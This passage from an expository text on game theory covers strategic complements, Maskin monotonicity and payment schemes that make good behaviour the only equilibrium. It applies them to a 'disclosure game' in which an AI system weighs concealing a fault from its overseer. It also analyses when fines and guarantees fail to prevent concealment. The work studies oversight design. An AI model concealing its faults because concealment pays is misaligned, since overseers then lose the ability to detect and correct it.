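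Suppose two countries each choose a stock of weapons from 0 to 10. Each country's best stock is 2 plus half of the other's, and it does worse the further it is from this. Neither country will hold less than 2. Each can work this out about the other, so neither will hold less than 3, then 3.5, and so on. By the same reasoning, neither will hold more than 7, then 5.5, then 4.75, and so on. The bounds converge to 4, so we can predict the outcome without assuming that the countries start with correct beliefs about each other. As van Damme notes, a game with strategic complements can always be solved this way if it has only one equilibrium.

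The disclosure game is also supermodular if we count disclosing and leniency as the higher actions. Disclosing gives the AI system a payoff 2 lower than concealing if the overseer is strict, and 1 higher if the overseer is lenient. But the bounds don't help predict what the players will do, because the highest equilibrium is disclosing and leniency, and the lowest is concealing and strictness. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that this can happen.

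Even wide bounds can be useful for predicting the effect of a change. Milgrom and Roberts show that if a change makes higher actions more attractive to the players, neither the highest nor the lowest equilibrium can fall. In the disclosure game, raising the bonus b for cooperation can create the disclosure equilibrium or remove the concealment equilibrium, but never the reverse.

This doesn't hold for the mixed equilibrium. With a bonus of b, both players cooperate with probability (2 − b)/3, so raising b from 0 to 0.5 lowers the probability of disclosure from 2/3 to 1/2. The bonus gives the overseer an extra reason to be lenient, so the AI system has to disclose less often to keep the overseer indifferent. So the claim that a bonus for cooperation never reduces disclosure is true if we compare the highest or the lowest equilibria before and after the change, but false if we compare the mixed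 ones. It may also be false if the players switch equilibria when the bonus is introduced.

According to the survey *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024), researchers are now extending these methods to areas such as mean-field games, which model very large populations.

### Making good behaviour the only equilibrium

Someone who can change the payoffs can aim to make good behaviour an equilibrium or, more strongly, to make it the only equilibrium. The economist Eric Maskin studied the stronger aim in work that he circulated from 1977 and published in 1999. In his model, the person designing the rules knows which outcomes are desirable for each set of preferences the players might have, but doesn't know which set they have. The designer therefore wants rules under which every equilibrium gives a desirable outcome, whatever the players' preferences are.

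Maskin found that a designer can write rules under which every equilibrium is desirable only if the designer's goals satisfy a condition called monotonicity. Suppose an outcome is desirable under one set of preferences, and those preferences change without anyone coming to prefer an alternative to it that they didn't prefer before. Monotonicity requires that the outcome remain desirable. Otherwise the strategies that led to it would still be an equilibrium, since nobody would have a new reason to deviate, but they would now produce an undesirable outcome.

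Making the desired outcome the only equilibrium can cost more than making it one of several. *Contracting for Coordination* (Halac, 2024) gives an example with two workers. Working costs a worker 1 if the other also works and 2 if the other is idle. If an employer pays each slightly more than 1 for working, both working is an equilibrium. But a worker who expects the other to be idle would lose almost 1 by working, so both being idle is also an equilibrium. To remove this second equilibrium, the employer can pay one worker slightly more than 2, so that this worker works whatever the other does. The other worker can then count on not working alone and needs only slightly more than 1. The total cost to the employer rises from about 2 to about 3, and two identical workers receive different pay.

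*Costless Coordination through Public Contracting* (Yuan, 2026) proposes a way to avoid both the extra cost and the unequal pay. Workers publicly choose between the messages "collaborate" and "monopolize", and the combination of messages determines their bonuses. The result assumes that workers repeatedly discard weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. This is a stronger assumption than that workers discard only strategies that are always worse than some alternative.

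The gap between the two aims comes from actions that reinforce each other. If one person's work instead makes another's less worthwhile, someone who is willing to work when everyone else does will be even more willing when fewer do. Halac shows that the cheaper scheme is then enough. However, *Contracting against a Non-contractible Outsider* (2025) finds that the gap can return if the designer can't contract with one of the players. Suppose a firm is more willing to expand when its rival is smaller, and the rival shrinks when it expects the firm to expand. The rival's expectation then makes expansion more attractive to the firm, even though each firm's expansion discourages the other's.

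### Two changes to the disclosure game

To remove an equilibrium, a change has to make some player want to leave it. A fine of 1.5 on concealing a fault from a lenient overseer doesn't do this in the disclosure game. It lowers the AI system's payoff from 3 to 1.5 in that situation, so disclosing is better when

4p > 1.5p + 2(1 − p), or p > 4/9.

The system now needs much less confidence in the overseer. But if the overseer is strict, the system still gets 2 by concealing and 0 by disclosing, so concealment with strictness remains an equilibrium. A larger fine would reduce the required confidence further, but never to zero. Concealment also remains risk-dominant under the fine of 1.5, because the product of the players' losses from deviating is 4 at the concealment equilibrium and 2.5 at the disclosure equilibrium.

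Now suppose that, instead of imposing a fine, a third party guarantees the overseer a payoff of 2.5 rather than 0 if it is lenient and the AI system conceals. Leniency is then dominant for the overseer, giving it 4 instead of 3 if the system discloses and 2.5 instead of 2 if the system conceals. The AI system can work this out and does better to disclose. Disclosure with leniency is therefore the only equilibrium, and the guarantor pays nothing because the system doesn't conceal.

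| | Original game | Fine of 1.5 | Guarantee of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system's threshold | 2/3 | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| Overseer's threshold | 2/3 | 2/3 | None (leniency is dominant) |
| Pure equilibria | Disclosure, concealment | Disclosure, concealment | Disclosure |

The guarantee changes what the AI system does by changing what it can expect from the overseer, without changing any of the AI system's payoffs. Deposit insurance works similarly, since depositors who are sure of getting their money back have no reason to join a run on the bank.

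The guarantee is free because it depends on both the overseer's and the AI system's actions. Halac's employer has to pay because each worker's payment depends only on that worker's own action. Similarly, if the guarantor's payment could depend only on whether the overseer was lenient, it would have to pay the overseer more than 2 every time.

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that, in a finite game where each player has at least two strategies, a third party can make each player's strategy in any given equilibrium dominant by promising payments for particular outcomes. The third party pays nothing if all the players follow those strategies. For an outcome that isn't an equilibrium, the minimum cost is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player gains 2 by abandoning mutual cooperation, so making cooperation dominant for both would cost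 4 each time.

The same method can also secure bad equilibria. Someone who wanted concealment could promise the AI system slightly more than 1 for concealing from a lenient overseer, and the overseer slightly more than 1 for being strict with a system that discloses. Concealing and being strict would then be dominant strategies, and again nobody would have to pay. A promise that never has to be paid can therefore secure an outcome even if the outcome is bad or the players wouldn't have reached it otherwise.

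### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee still works if a few overseers ignore it, because the AI system does better to disclose as long as it thinks more than two-thirds of overseers will be lenient. If AI systems conceal by mistake in 5 per cent of cases, the guarantor loses an average of 0.125 per case, which is small but more than the nothing it would lose without such mistakes.

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the third party can observe what the players do and that the players trust it to pay. Both assumptions may be wrong here. Concealed faults are hard to observe, and if half of them never come to light, the guarantee of 2.5 is worth only 1.25 to the overseer. Leniency is then no longer dominant, and the concealment equilibrium returns. To make leniency dominant again, the guarantor would have to promise more than 4. But then an overseer who discovered a concealed fault would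 be better off than one whose system had disclosed it, and might be tempted to make false claims.

Doubts about the guarantor have a similar effect. Leniency is dominant only if the overseer thinks the guarantor is more than 80 per cent likely to pay, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. At 70 per cent, the concealment equilibrium returns, but the guarantee still helps because it lowers the overseer's threshold from 2/3 to 1/5. Such doubts may be reasonable if one guarantor covers many overseers whose systems could all fail at once.

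Mistakes about the payoffs are more serious. Suppose the AI system gets 5, not 3, from concealing a fault from a lenient overseer. Concealing is then dominant, so the system conceals every time. The guarantee still makes the overseer lenient, so the guarantor pays 2.5 each time. Without the guarantee, the overseer would at least have been strict.

Adding the fine would prevent this by lowering the system's payoff from concealment to 3.5, below the 4 it gets from disclosing. The fine alone can't remove the bad equilibrium, while a system that prefers to exploit leniency would still conceal if there were only the guarantee. With both in place, disclosure is the only equilibrium as long as the system's payoff from concealment before the fine is below 5.5.

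### Can an answer be too wide to use?

One objection to reporting every equilibrium is that the result may not help anyone decide what to do. In the disclosure game, the probability of disclosure could be 0, 2/3 or 1, so an overseer who asks whether to expect disclosure learns nothing new.

Selecting one equilibrium gives a more definite answer, but that answer is only as reliable as the argument for the selection. If the argument is weak, giving the range of outcomes across all the equilibria is more accurate. The overseer can also see from that range that it needs to learn more about the AI system's expectations, since further study of the payoffs won't settle which equilibrium will occur.

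Many decisions don't require predicting which equilibrium will occur. Suppose the overseer can buy the guarantee for a fee. The overseer gets 4 if it has the guarantee. Without the guarantee, it gets 4 in the disclosure equilibrium and 2 in the concealment equilibrium. Ignoring the mixed equilibrium, let c be the probability of the concealment equilibrium. The guarantee is then worth 2c on average, so at a fee of 0.1 the overseer should buy it if c is above 5 per cent, even if disclosure is more likely.

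At a fee of 1, the overseer should buy the guarantee only if c is above 50 per cent, so the decision depends on which equilibrium is selected. An overseer that considers only the worst case would buy at any fee below 2, which is too cautious if there is good evidence that the players will reach the disclosure equilibrium. The objection is therefore right about some decisions, and an analyst can identify them by checking whether the best choice changes between equilibria. This check may be difficult in large games, but *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria* (2024) shows that strategic complements make the effects of a change easier to analyse.

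### How to state an incentive claim

A complete incentive claim has six parts. The table applies them to the claim that the AI system in the disclosure game has an incentive to conceal its fault.

| What to state | Disclosure game |
|---|---|
| The game: players, actions, payoffs, and what each player knows when it chooses | An AI system and its overseer choose once, without seeing each other's choice, and both know the original payoffs |
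| The solution concept | Nash equilibrium, including mixed equilibria |
| The equilibria found, and whether there could be others | Disclosure with leniency, concealment with strictness, and one mixed equilibrium; there are no others |
| The quantifier: some equilibrium, every equilibrium, or a named one | The system conceals in some equilibria but not in all |
| The selection argument and its evidence | Concealment is risk-dominant, and people in randomly matched groups often drift towards the safe action when the threshold is high; fixed pairs often do better, and evidence from language models is mixed |
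| What would reverse the claim | Anything that makes the system more than two-thirds sure of leniency, such as a record of lenient treatment or a credible guarantee to the overseer |

The easiest part of a claim to leave out is the quantifier, which specifies whether the claim holds in every equilibrium or in at least one. Hammond and colleagues build it into their causal questions. How the equilibria were found matters most in large games, where a search may miss some, so a claim about every equilibrium needs a complete search or a proof.
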